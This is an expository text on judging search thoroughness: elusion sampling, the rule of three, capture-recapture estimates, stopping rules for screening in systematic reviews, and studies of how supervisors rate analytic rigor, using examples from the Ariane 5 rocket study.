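Elusion = relevant documents in the sample ÷ documents in the sample

Multiplying the elusion by the size of the pile gives an estimate of how many relevant documents it holds.

Suppose analyst 5 had read all 419 documents in his home query instead of the 28 he opened. About 1,581 of the 2,000 reports would remain. Suppose he then drew 300 of these at random and found none that would change his briefing. He would need a narrow standard of relevance such as this because more than half of the collection dealt with the accident.

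His estimate of the elusion is zero, but the reports outside the sample could still include relevant ones. To find out how many, suppose that a share p of the pile is relevant. Each report he draws is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are irrelevant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which an empty sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

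Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For 300 reports the limit is 1%, or about 16 of the 1,581. An exact calculation gives 14, because it allows for the sample being almost a fifth of the pile.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can say only that its rate is probably below 3%.

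The 16 reports are an upper limit, and the most likely number is lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who choose such limits to be cautious can make errors when they use them in later calculations. It recommends combining the sample with whatever else they know about how common the item is.

The test depends on the reader recognising a relevant document, and analyst 6 might have overlooked a contradiction in a sampled report too. It also covers only the collection, so it cannot detect a report in a database that nobody searched.

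Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. If the 419 documents included 250 relevant ones and 16 remain in the pile, recall is 250 ÷ 266, or 94%. If they included only 60, recall could be as low as 60 ÷ 76, or 79%, even though the sample still contained no relevant documents.

### Why an empty sample says little about rare reports

Analyst 5's query had left out two or three of the nine high-profit documents. If it left out three, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is:

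(1,281 ÷ 1,581) × (1,280 ÷ 1,580) × (1,279 ÷ 1,579) = 0.53

The sample would miss all three about 53% of the time. If there were only two, it would miss both 66% of the time. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the three, he would have to read 998 of the 1,581 reports. Random sampling can show that relevant reports are uncommon but can't rule out a rare one.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give a formula for how much an unsuccessful search should change someone's mind. Let b₀ be the probability, before the search, that a decisive document exists, and let M be the probability that the search would have missed it if it did. Afterwards the probability is:

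b = (b₀ × M) ÷ (b₀ × M + 1 − b₀)

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the pile contains one decisive report. A random sample of 300 would miss it 81% of the time, so finding nothing in the sample lowers the probability only to 45%. Now suppose he reads 300 reports returned by new queries that would find such a report 80% of the time. M is then 0.2, and finding nothing lowers the probability to 17%.

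So for rare reports, the analyst does better to search again with different words or to look through documents that nearly matched his query, as Blair and Maron did. But the 80% is his own guess about how good his queries are, and the lawyers in that study made a similar guess and were badly wrong. A random sample does not depend on such a guess, so it is worth using despite its weakness.

### Comparing two searches

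Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method, called capture-recapture, to an 1896 study of fish in a Danish fjord. It also works for documents when two people search the same collection separately and then compare their lists.

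Suppose the first searcher finds 60 relevant documents, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's documents. If she also found half of all the relevant documents, her 50 are half of the total:

Total ≈ (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30, or 80 different documents, so they missed about 20.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman for small numbers. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

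Total ≈ (61 × 51) ÷ 31 − 1 = 99

With the variance formula they give, the 95% interval is 84 to 115 documents, so the searchers missed between 4 and 35. Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is always lower than an exact average calculated from the same assumptions. Their formula for that average gives 23 missed documents here instead of 19, a small gap that grows when the two lists have few documents in common.

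The assumptions matter more than the choice of formula. The searchers must work independently, and every relevant document must be equally easy to find. Two people who both search for "accident" break these assumptions. Suppose that 100 relevant documents contain the word and another 50 use only the phrase "unfortunate situation". The searchers find 60 and 50 of the first 100, with 30 in common. They calculate a total of 100, because the overlap can't reveal the 50 documents that neither could find. The true total is 150, so they have missed 70 documents rather than the estimated 20.

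The estimate can be too low even if the searchers work independently. Suppose 50 documents are easy to find, and each searcher finds 90% of them, while 100 are hard to find, and each searcher finds 10%. Each searcher finds about 55 documents, and 41 or 42 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 73, less than half the true 150. If the searchers divide the work, with one taking newspapers and the other trade magazines, the estimate is too high because their lists hardly overlap.

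Spoor and colleagues reduced the problem by searching ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine* for randomised trials in two ways, once through the Medline database and once by going through the issues by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total and that 2 of them (interval 0 to 6) had been missed by both searches. The hand searchers had overlooked some articles, while the Medline search missed others because indexers had labelled them badly or the abstracts did not describe the study design. Since the two searches failed for different reasons, the estimate is more believable than one from two people's keyword searches. An analyst could do something similar by reading every report one magazine published over a few months and comparing the relevant ones with the results of a query.

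Two lists are not enough to tell whether the searches were independent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which reviews the use of the method for counting patients, recommends at least three sources. With more sources, the researcher has to choose a statistical model of how they depend on each other, and the choice can change the estimate a lot. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison by Rücker and colleagues on a review about blocked bile duct stents. The model they chose by hand gave an estimate of 82 missed articles, and an automated method gave 127. For a review on sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188.

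### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers run elusion tests to show that a party searched its own files properly before handing documents to the other side. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which the two sides fought over emails. A special master appointed by the court to oversee such disputes worked with them on an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. The test had to sample both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had rejected.

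According to the court record on FindLaw, the pile held 590,706 documents. The plaintiff sampled 2,397 and found two that it should have handed over. That is an elusion of 0.08%, or about 490 missed documents in the whole pile, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,550. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many documents the search had found and what the missed ones contained. The order gave the two sides until 20 March 2023 to discuss whether to change the search terms. Neither side raised the test again until a conference on 11 April.

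*An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) describes a pass-or-fail version that some lawyers use. They decide the highest elusion they would accept, calculate the sample size, and pass the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. For a maximum of 0.5% at 95% confidence, the rule of three gives a sample of 3 ÷ 0.005, or 600 documents. The search for emails about the fan would have failed this test.

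ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that lawyers often prefer elusion tests when relevant documents are scarce. A random sample of the whole collection would contain too few relevant documents to estimate recall directly, a problem Blair and Maron also had. An elusion test needs less reading, and its result is easier to understand.

In *The Elusion Illusion*, ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have marked relevant or irrelevant. Suppose reviewers of the 419 documents above marked 250 relevant and 169 irrelevant, but 40 of the 169 were actually relevant. A sample of the unread pile cannot reveal those 40. Recall could be as low as 250 ÷ (250 + 40 + 16), or 82%, while the estimate from the elusion test alone would be at least 94%.

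An article in Ediscovery Bulletin (2016) argues instead that elusion and other statistical "rituals" have put lawyers off technology-assisted review. It says they are unnecessary with continuous active learning, in which a classifier keeps learning from the reviewers' decisions and shows them the documents most likely to be relevant next. But reviewers who work this way still have to decide when to stop.

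### Stopping a ranked review

Medical researchers face the same decision in systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. They often have thousands of abstracts to screen, and software can put the ones most likely to be relevant first. If the ranking is good, they will find nearly all the relevant studies early and could skip the remaining abstracts.

Many reviewers stop by a rule of thumb, such as after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this rule on 21 collections that people had already screened in full, simulating 100 reviews of each. The rule saved an average of 41% of the reading but fell short of 95% recall in 39% of the reviews. In the worst 5% of reviews, recall was as low as 53%, according to Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024),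 in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*.

They proposed a statistical test instead:

1. Screen the abstracts in ranked order until relevant ones become scarce, then draw at random from those that remain.
2. Choose a target recall, such as 95%, and calculate K, the smallest number of relevant abstracts among the remaining ones that would put recall below the target.
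3. Calculate the probability of finding as few relevant abstracts as the sample contains if K of them remained.
4. Stop if that probability is below 5%. Otherwise, draw another abstract and repeat the calculation.

K is the number of relevant abstracts found so far divided by 0.95, minus the number found before the sampling began, plus 1, rounded down. If analyst 5 had found 250 relevant reports before sampling, K would be 250 ÷ 0.95 − 250 + 1, which rounds down to 14. If 14 relevant reports remained among the 1,581, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 5.2% of the time. He could not stop yet, but he could if the next four reports he sampled were also irrelevant.

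If he had found only 60 relevant reports, K would be 4, because missing even four would put recall below 95%. He would then need to read 833 irrelevant reports in a row, more than half of the pile. The researchers had the same problem with a collection of 5,999 abstracts, 47 of them relevant. The simulated reviewers had found 45 of the 47, more than 95%, with 5,029 abstracts still unread. To show that they had reached the target, they had to rule out three relevant abstracts among those 5,029, which would take nearly 3,200 irrelevant ones in a row.

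This test missed the 95% target in 3.3% of the simulated reviews and saved 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the abstracts already read in ranked order as if they were a random sample did better, missing the target in 0.95% and saving 17%. It relies on the unread abstracts being no more likely to be relevant than those just read. Both versions repeat the test many times, which makes a pass by luck more likely. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not correct for this, but the low failure rates suggest that it did little harm.

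Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulated screenings of five reviews and found that none of the simple rules they tested reliably found every relevant study. Estimating the number of relevant studies from an initial sample, then stopping once that many had been found, worked in 2% of the simulations. To reach the last relevant abstract, reviewers had to read an average of 2.9% of the abstracts in one review and 76.9% in another, so no fixed percentage would suit both. Finding every relevant study is a much harder goal than 95% recall. They did not try the statistical test.

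*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections. These are some of the results for a recall target of 95%. Some abstracts were still unread when a review reached its target, and extra reading is the share of these that reviewers read before stopping.

| Stopping method | Reviews that missed the target | Average recall | Extra reading |
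| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Estimate from the ranking scores, with a margin for error | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Curve fitted to the relevant abstracts found so far | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| Estimate from the initial random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
| Estimate from the ranking scores alone | 91% | 24% | −28% |

The negative figure means this method usually stopped before the target. The method with a margin for error sometimes stopped too early at lower targets. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test never stopped too early at any target. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison, as the paper discloses, but the code and simulation data are public, so others can check the result.

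The test seems too cautious. At 95% confidence, it allows up to 5% of reviews to miss the target, but none did, and they found almost everything. Repke and colleagues found that a lower confidence level cut the extra reading by an average of 23% without making the test unsafe. However, they left out collections with fewer than 1,000 abstracts and those in which fewer than 1% were relevant, so their results don't cover an analyst looking for three reports among 1,581.

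Reviewers often don't explain how they decided to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews in which software excluded some studies without a person reading them, and 57 of those reviews did not state their stopping rule. Callaghan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes many medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early.

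### When one document settles the question

A recall target is a poor guide when some documents matter much more than others. About 1,200 reports in the rocket collection were relevant, so an analyst with 95% recall would still have missed 60, which could include all nine high-profit documents. Fletcher and Stevenson point out that low recall can be enough in patent examination, because an examiner who finds one earlier publication describing the whole invention can stop, however many others remain.

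Their rule weighs the cost of more reading against the cost of a mistake, as in the earlier example of an analyst's hour, but one document at a time. Suppose someone is deciding whether to file a patent application, and filing when the invention is not new would cost $20,000 more than not filing. There is a 10% chance that some publication rules out the patent and, if so, a 0.5% chance that it is the next document. Reading that document is worth 0.1 × 0.005 × $20,000, or $10, so if it costs $5 to read, the person should continue.

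Fletcher and Stevenson's own formula gives a different answer. It multiplies the chance that the next document is decisive by the value of knowing the truth for certain. Both already include the 10% chance that a decisive document exists, so the formula counts that chance twice. This makes the next document worth only $1, so the person would stop. In patent searches, the error grows as the person finds nothing and the chance of a decisive document falls, which is when they have to decide whether to stop. In Fletcher and Stevenson's simulations of patent and medical searches, their rules still generally did better than recall targets, under the costs and payoffs they chose.

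The approach also requires an estimate of how likely a decisive document is to appear at each position in the ranking. This estimate comes from earlier searches whose answers are known. An analyst asking a question nobody has asked before has no such record and would have to guess.

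## Judging whether someone else's analysis is thorough enough

Analysts who are willing to read more can use random samples and repeated searches to see how much they have missed. A supervisor approving a finished report often has only the report to go on, and it can read well even if the search behind it was shallow. In the rocket study, the quick group's briefings covered almost as many items as the slow group's, so an official who heard only the briefings could not have told from their coverage which analyst had opened four documents and which had opened 29.

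A supervisor must either send a report to the person who asked for it or have the analyst do more work first, without knowing how thorough the work has been. In *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007) call this the supervisor's dilemma. They took up the problem after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights, and because those flights landed safely, NASA came to treat the foam as a maintenance matter. Investigators later found that managers had relied on analyses that looked thorough but were not.

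### Two reports on natural gas

Zelik and colleagues wrote two reports on the same question and asked nine professional intelligence analysts to act as the supervisor. The question was what the main obstacles were to meeting American energy needs with liquefied natural gas, which is cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. The researchers presented the reports as the work of two junior analysts with similar backgrounds, who had each spent a few hours on the task over a couple of days.

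The researchers prepared two reports, one meant to reflect a thorough process and the other a shallow one. They wrote the thorough report with a gas industry expert. It named four obstacles: terrorist attacks, accidental releases, resistance to building in lightly populated areas, and falling property values. For the shallow report, they cut down a published forecast that favoured gas imports. The shortened version blamed the lack of a national energy policy for letting local environmental groups hold up import terminals. The researchers also added a chart of gas prices that was irrelevant to the question.

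The nine participants were volunteers with a median of 20 years of experience, and none knew much about natural gas. Each had up to 15 minutes to read both reports, which were two pages long, and then discussed them with the researchers.

The participants disagreed about which report was better. Three thought the thorough report was more factual, and three thought the shallow one was. Seven noticed that the thorough report focused heavily on terrorism, and some took this as a sign of bias. One participant said that the shallow report "looked a little more rigorous" because it had charts, though most participants saw that the chart did not address the question.

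### What the records changed

The researchers then offered participants seven kinds of records showing how each junior analyst had worked. Before opening any, participants ranked the seven kinds by how useful each would be for judging rigor, with 1 as the most useful.

| Record | Thorough process | Shallow process | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key documents | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Hypotheses considered | 5 | 3 | 2.2 |
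| Collaborations with others | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Research notes | 17 pages | None | 4.1 |
| Documents read | 26 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Query targets | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Folders used for storage | 7 | 4 | 6.6 |

The participants ranked the queries sixth, although half of the good documents that the rocket analysts missed never appeared in their search results. A supervisor who looks only at the key documents and hypotheses cannot tell whether the query left out better reports, but one who sees the query can check in a few minutes by trying different words.

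After up to 15 minutes with the records, the participants judged the two analyses again.

| Judgement | Before the records | After the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough process is more rigorous | 6 | 7 |
| Shallow process is more rigorous | 3 | 2 |
| Thorough report is ready to send | 2 | 0 |
| Shallow report is ready to send | 1 | 1 |
| Neither report is ready to send | 6 | 8 |

Five of the nine changed their minds about which process was more rigorous. All three who had chosen the shallow process switched to the thorough one, but two of the six who had chosen the thorough process switched to the shallow one. So the records raised the number who agreed with the researchers' design by only one. If each of the five switches had been equally likely to go either way, three or more would have gone to the thorough process half the time.

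Zelik and colleagues conclude that seeing the process influences judgements of rigor. The counts support this, but they don't show that the judgements become more accurate. No comparison group judged the reports twice without seeing the records, so some participants might have changed their minds just by thinking longer. Participants also misjudged the records' influence. Half of those who said the records had only confirmed their opinion or would not affect it changed their judgement.

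The records did make two participants stricter. Both had thought the thorough report was good enough to send, but changed their minds. The shallow report was the only one anyone would still send. The participant who chose it agreed that the process behind the thorough report was more rigorous, but said this did not make the report better. He had liked the shallow report partly because it suited a policymaker.

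Seven of the nine participants said they would normally check an analysis by talking to the analyst or sending questions, and all nine wanted to see the sources. A conversation might have answered some of the questions the records left open. The participants generally cared more about why the junior analysts had done something than about what they had done. One wanted a timeline of how the hypotheses had changed.

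### Eight attributes of rigor

The researchers were surprised that so few participants would send either report, because professional analysts had helped develop both. Participants asked about many different parts of the junior analysts' work, but none asked directly whether they had used a particular method, such as analysis of competing hypotheses, even though rigor usually means following a strict procedure.

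Zelik and colleagues therefore redefined rigor as whether an analysis is sufficient for its purpose, given the time available and the decision that depends on it. They derived eight attributes of rigor from the participants' comments and other studies of analysts, and rate each as low, moderate or high. The examples in this table apply their definitions to the rocket question.

| Attribute | What it covers | Low | High |
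| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis exploration | How many explanations the analyst considers | Accepts a steering fault from the first article | Compares steering, engine and software faults, and looks for evidence that separates them |
| Information search | How deep and wide the search goes | Opens a few articles from one query | Runs differently worded queries in several databases |
| Information validation | How well the analyst checks sources against each other | Repeats one article's account of the swivel | Compares several accounts and reads the inquiry board's own report |
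| Stance analysis | How well the analyst understands a source's point of view | Notices that a project scientist sounds bitter | Finds out what the scientist and his agency stood to gain or lose |
| Sensitivity analysis | How well the analyst understands the limits of the conclusion | Accepts an explanation because it sounds right | Works out what would remain if the main source were wrong |
| Specialist collaboration | How far the analyst draws on expert knowledge | Consults nobody | Talks to a leading guidance engineer, or is one |
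| Information synthesis | How far the analyst goes beyond collecting facts | Lists what each article reported | Explains how reused software shut down both guidance units, and why it cannot explain the roll |
| Explanation critique | How closely other people examine the reasoning | Shows the draft to nobody | Has colleagues mark the strong and weak inferences |

Specialist collaboration and explanation critique both involve other people, but an analyst can have one without the other. An engineer could supply facts about guidance software without seeing the briefing, and a colleague who knows nothing about rockets could point out that a conclusion rests on one article.

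Zelik and colleagues rated both gas analyses using the participants' comments. The next table gives their ratings beside those a rater might give two of the rocket analysts, 9 and 7. Analyst 9 searched narrowly, opening four documents. Analyst 7 opened 14. Analyst 5 opened 28, but the table uses analyst 7 because the records show more about how he checked claims.

| Attribute | Gas, thorough | Gas, shallow | Rocket, analyst 7 | Rocket, analyst 9 |
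| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis exploration | Low | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Information search | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Information validation | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Stance analysis | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Sensitivity analysis | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Specialist collaboration | Moderate | Low | Low | Low |
| Information synthesis | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low |
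| Explanation critique | Moderate | Low | Low | Low |

The shallow gas analysis scored higher than the thorough one on information synthesis and matched it on three other attributes. Zelik and colleagues suggest that this is why the participants disagreed, since someone who cares most about synthesis could reasonably prefer the shallow report. That is plausible, but they built the scale partly from the same participants' comments, so it was likely to fit their views. No independent raters scored the analyses to check the results.

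Analyst 9 gets the lowest rating throughout. He did not compare the article that blamed the software with the early news story he relied on, or ask what that story's writer could have known. Analyst 7 used cues such as date to choose between the two accounts of the swivel, but did not research the writers' backgrounds, so his stance analysis is rated moderate. His sensitivity analysis is rated low because he did not work out how well supported his choice was.

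The moderate ratings for analyst 7 are debatable. He weighed two explanations of one detail, but he already knew the cause of the accident when he started, and another rater might call his hypothesis exploration low. We also learn little about either man from two of the attributes, because the researchers had them work alone. Rating search and reasoning separately still helps a supervisor, who would know to ask analyst 9 to read more and analyst 7 to check his sources.

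An analysis with a low rating can still reach the right answer, as analyst 8's briefing showed. The attributes describe how much an analyst did to avoid mistakes, and an analyst who did little can be lucky.

### Whether rigor goes with accuracy

The eight attributes have spread beyond the original study. David Moore used a measure of rigor in his book *Sensemaking* to compare how different teams of analysts worked. Patterson, one of the scale's creators, called this the first such comparison in intelligence analysis. MandE's *Analytic Rigour in Information Analysis*, a blog post for people who evaluate programmes, summarised the scale. This wider use doesn't show that analysts with higher ratings are right more often.

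The closest test, which used a different scale, is Manger and van der Weide's *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (2025). It covered 105 reports from a four-week course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Each report predicted a specific event and gave its likelihood. The researchers checked whether the events had happened and scored the reports against American intelligence standards.

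Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2019), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, list nine of these standards, such as describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. Manger and van der Weide scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven of them, and the average total was 8.2 out of 21.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Dutch analysts use "likely" for probabilities from 60% to 90%, so the researchers treated it as 75%. If a likely event happened, the score was (0.75 − 1)², or 0.06. If it did not, the score was 0.75², or 0.56.

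More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, but the relationship was fairly weak. The correlation was −0.36, so the reports' rigor rankings accounted for about 13% of the variation in their accuracy rankings.

The difference was clearer when the researchers counted each forecast as right or wrong and left out the 25 that gave even odds. Of the other 80, about a fifth were wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong forecast, the correct one came from the more rigorous report about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Reports that gave even odds were less rigorous than those with correct forecasts and about as rigorous as those with wrong ones. Only 28% of the events given even odds happened, so many of these forecasts seem to reflect weak analysis rather than a truly uncertain future.

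The study's results are hard to apply to the supervisor's problem. The raters scored finished reports, not the searches behind them, and a polished report might score well despite a poor search. Considering alternatives and describing sources, the standards closest to hypothesis exploration and information validation, had no significant correlation with the Brier score. The correlation came from the other standards, such as logical argument and explaining uncertainty. Even that correlation may not be causal, because a good analyst may both argue more clearly and forecast better.

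Differences between years could also explain part of the link between rigor and accuracy. In 2021 the reports averaged only 6.65 points for rigor, and 45% of the forecasts that leaned one way were wrong. Manger and van der Weide attribute the errors mainly to unusual uncertainty that year. Their main tests combined all the years, so a year with low rigor and poor forecasts would strengthen the correlation even if rigor made no difference within any year.

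Two raters trained together until they agreed well on ten reports, then divided the rest, so most reports had only one rater. Earlier research that Manger and van der Weide cite found that single raters agreed poorly on this scale, while groups of three agreed well. The raters scored rigor before they looked up the outcomes, but the forecasts concerned real security events, some of which the raters may have remembered.

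Manger and van der Weide write that little is known about the validity or reliability of Zelik and colleagues' scale, and suggest testing it against accuracy in the same way. A better test for supervisors would score the process records as well as the reports. Researchers could give analysts questions whose answers the researchers already know, then have one group of supervisors rate the analysts with the records and another group rate them without. If the records help, the supervisors who see them should be better at identifying wrong answers. The rocket study came close because the researchers kept detailed records and knew the answer, but eight briefings are too few to test a scale with eight attributes.

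### Objections to the scale

People can read the same record in opposite ways. One participant in the gas study thought collaboration showed that an analyst had done his homework. Another thought that an analyst who only discussed an initial search with somebody had not grasped the scope of the problem. Two participants who switched to the shallow process disagreed about its analyst, who had consulted others once. One praised the good collaboration, and the other remarked that the analyst had not really collaborated.

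The scale settles part of this disagreement by definition. It treats neither asking for help nor not needing it as a weakness, so a leading expert gets a high rating for specialist collaboration without consulting anyone. But a supervisor still has to decide from the record whether one conversation was enough. One participant argued that analysts should accept other people's methods, even ones they do not understand, if the results hold up. That is harder for a supervisor, who has to judge the work before anyone knows whether they do.

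Ratings can also reward visible effort. One participant who preferred the thorough gas report thought it was better because it had more behind it. The researchers acknowledge that the number of documents read reflects an analyst's experience as well as rigor, since someone who knows a subject needs to read less. If analysts' careers depended on the ratings, they could raise their scores by opening documents without reading them, adding hypotheses they never took seriously, and sending drafts to friends.

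Even an honest analyst's work can look more thorough than it was. A document log would show that analyst 6 had opened both articles about the rocket's swivel, and a supervisor might wrongly conclude that he had compared them. The log of claims described earlier would help more, because it would have to show how he handled the conflict between the articles. As a partial solution, Zelik and colleagues want software to convey why an analyst made each choice. They warn that unclear records may only reinforce what a supervisor already believes.

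Supervisors may also misjudge why an analysis is weak. Some participants took weaknesses in the records as signs that the junior analysts lacked ability, though a short deadline could have caused the same weaknesses. The researchers had told participants that the analysts were junior, which probably encouraged this interpretation. A supervisor who makes this mistake might replace the analyst instead of allowing another day.

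Some critics doubt that a standard scale suits analysis. According to *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)*, from the Hunt Lab, a University of Melbourne group that studies intelligence work, rigor does not require a fixed method or framework for every problem, and analysts should exercise it throughout their work, not only when someone reviews the final product. Zelik and colleagues would agree about fixed methods, since they define rigor by what the situation demands. *The Evolution of User Experiences and Interfaces for Delivering Context-Aware Recommendations* (Ganberg, Mullins and colleagues, 2017) describes a web application that uses the eight attributes to suggest changes to an analyst's workflow, so its advice can arrive while there is still time to search again.

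Others think that policymakers will ignore ratings. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that officials lack the time to compare analysts' methods, and that each official would ideally have a "Special Assistant for Rigor Enforcement." Some participants in the gas study agreed, and one said that officials often don't mind whether a report is right because it gives them someone to blame. Zelik and colleagues reply that supervisors and fellow analysts can still use the scale. No policymakers took part in their study, so they could not test whether officials judge rigor as analysts do. Two participants who worked as supervisors were initially more inclined to prefer the shallow report, which suggests a difference, but two people are too few to establish one.

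## Aids tested for widening the search

Sending a report back for more work helps little if the analyst repeats the same search. Researchers have proposed many aids that might help analysts search more widely, but have tested fewer of them. Some tests measured how much of the data people looked at. Others gave people all the evidence and recorded how they weighed it, so these tests cannot show whether an aid would lead anyone to read more.

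### Design ideas from the rocket study

After watching the rocket analysts, Patterson and colleagues developed nine ideas for software. They called the ideas design seeds because a developer could build any one into an existing program without the others. Their 2001 report presents them as animated mock-ups in which an imaginary analyst answers the question about Ariane 5.

One idea is a program that criticises queries. In the mock-up, the analyst enters "lost", "fail" and "explode" as words for the same idea, and the program suggests the broader forms "los\*", "fail\*" and "explo\*". The query returns 240 documents. To get fewer, the analyst also requires "destroy". The program warns that this is only another word for an idea already in the query, and lists better ways to narrow the results, such as date, source, length and language. The analyst keeps only the documents in English, which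 leaves 80. The same warning could have helped Analyst 6, who required a form of "fail" as well as a form of "destroy" or "explode".

How forceful such a program should be depends on why analysts search badly. If they don't know better methods, it could teach them. If they lack time, it could store earlier queries for them to reuse. If they just find typing synonyms a nuisance, it could refuse to run a query until they enter at least one for each idea. Patterson and colleagues thought forcing people might help, but warned that it would leave them less free to deal with situations the designers had not foreseen.

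Another mock-up shows how the results change as an analyst edits a query. When he adds "1996", the share of documents from that year rises from 52% to 64%, and the share from later years falls from 40% to 22%. An analyst who saw this might realise that the extra word was removing the reports most likely to contain updates. Analysts 6 and 9 required "1996", but their software showed only the number of results.

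Patterson and colleagues also wanted software to suggest high-profit documents. In their example, the program would look for documents that have more than a thousand words, come from a list of good sources, and are neither abstracts nor translations. Their report gives the lengths of the nine high-profit documents, and only five have more than a thousand words. The inquiry board is not on the researchers' sample list of good sources, so a program using that list would also have missed the board's own report and found four.

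Even four would have been an improvement, since the eight analysts opened fewer than two each on average. But nobody counted how many other long articles would have matched the definition and appeared alongside the four. The researchers also derived the definition from these same nine documents, so it may do worse on another question. They expected mistakes and recommended letting analysts see and change the criteria.

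To help analysts handle conflicts between reports, the researchers proposed a work area where the analyst collects short passages and the software keeps track of which document each came from. The analyst could mark a passage as uncertain or verified. During the rocket sessions, analysts recorded only broad distinctions like these, so the researchers doubted that anyone would use a tool that required more detail. A more ambitious program would check whether passages that seem to confirm each other have the same origin. Analysts call the false confidence that comes from passages with a shared origin "creeping validity".

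The idea for finding updates was the least developed. A program could remind the analyst to look for later reports or suggest some, but the researchers expected its suggestions to be wrong often. They had told one novice analyst that he should look for updates, and he replied that this would be very hard with his tools.

The 2001 report did not test whether any of the nine ideas improved an analyst's work. The researchers used mock-ups because they wanted analysts' reactions before building working programs, which teams become reluctant to abandon. One expert imagined a program that picked 100 documents out of 100,000 by theme. He wanted it to describe the other 99.9% as well, so that he could check that they did not matter. Later researchers built and tested displays that come close to this.

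### Showing people what they have not looked at

Researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada tested a display of this kind on 20 business students. Each student had an hour to look for signs of strong and weak performance at an online retailer, using 8,400 sales records with 24 columns, such as profit, region and days to ship. All the students drew charts with the same software. For ten of them, chosen at random, it also marked which columns they had already used and in which combinations.

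On average, students with the display asked 18.7 questions and used 16.6 of the 24 columns, while the others asked 9.7 questions and used 13.6 columns. Their findings also led to more new lines of inquiry (7.6 compared with 5.2), and they followed up their findings in at least as much depth. The reported t statistic of 31.6 for the number of questions does not fit the reported averages and standard deviations. Those give a t of about 3.9 and a p-value near .002, so the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

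The experiment measured breadth rather than accuracy. The task had no single correct answer, and the researchers removed incorrect findings before counting the rest. A display that marks unused columns will naturally lead people to use them, whether or not they matter. One student noticed from the display that they hadn't yet checked containers. But the researchers cited another student's question about sales and container type as an example of an invalid question, because the type of box should not affect sales.

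None of the ten students used a feature that showed which values within a column they had examined, and six ignored the display of how often they had used each column. They mostly wanted to know what they had and had not tried, which a simple tick mark would have shown.

The display relies on columns, which reports do not have, and the researchers said that extending it to other kinds of data would not be straightforward. A version for documents might use months and publications instead. It could have shown a rocket analyst that he had opened nothing from 1997, by which time reporters had learned that all four satellites would fly again.

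Wall, Blaha and colleagues (2017), in *Warning, Bias May Occur*, summarise other tests of such feedback, in which people explored more data and made more unique discoveries. They also propose that software calculate signs of bias from a log of what a person clicks on. They define six measures, each from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning stronger signs of bias.

One of the six compares how many categories of data a person has looked at with how many someone clicking at random would have reached. With Q categories and k clicks, the random clicker would reach on average:

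Expected categories = Q × (1 − (1 − 1/Q)ᵏ)

The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the number of categories the person reached to this expected number, or zero if the person reached more than expected.

This measure would make an ideal reader of the rocket collection look badly biased. Suppose the software sorts the reports into the twelve half-years from 1994 to 1999. Someone who opened nine documents at random, with each half-year equally likely, would reach 12 × (1 − (11/12)⁹), or about 6.5 half-years on average. An analyst who opened exactly the nine high-profit documents would reach only one, because all nine appeared in the second half of 1996, and would score 1 − 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.85.

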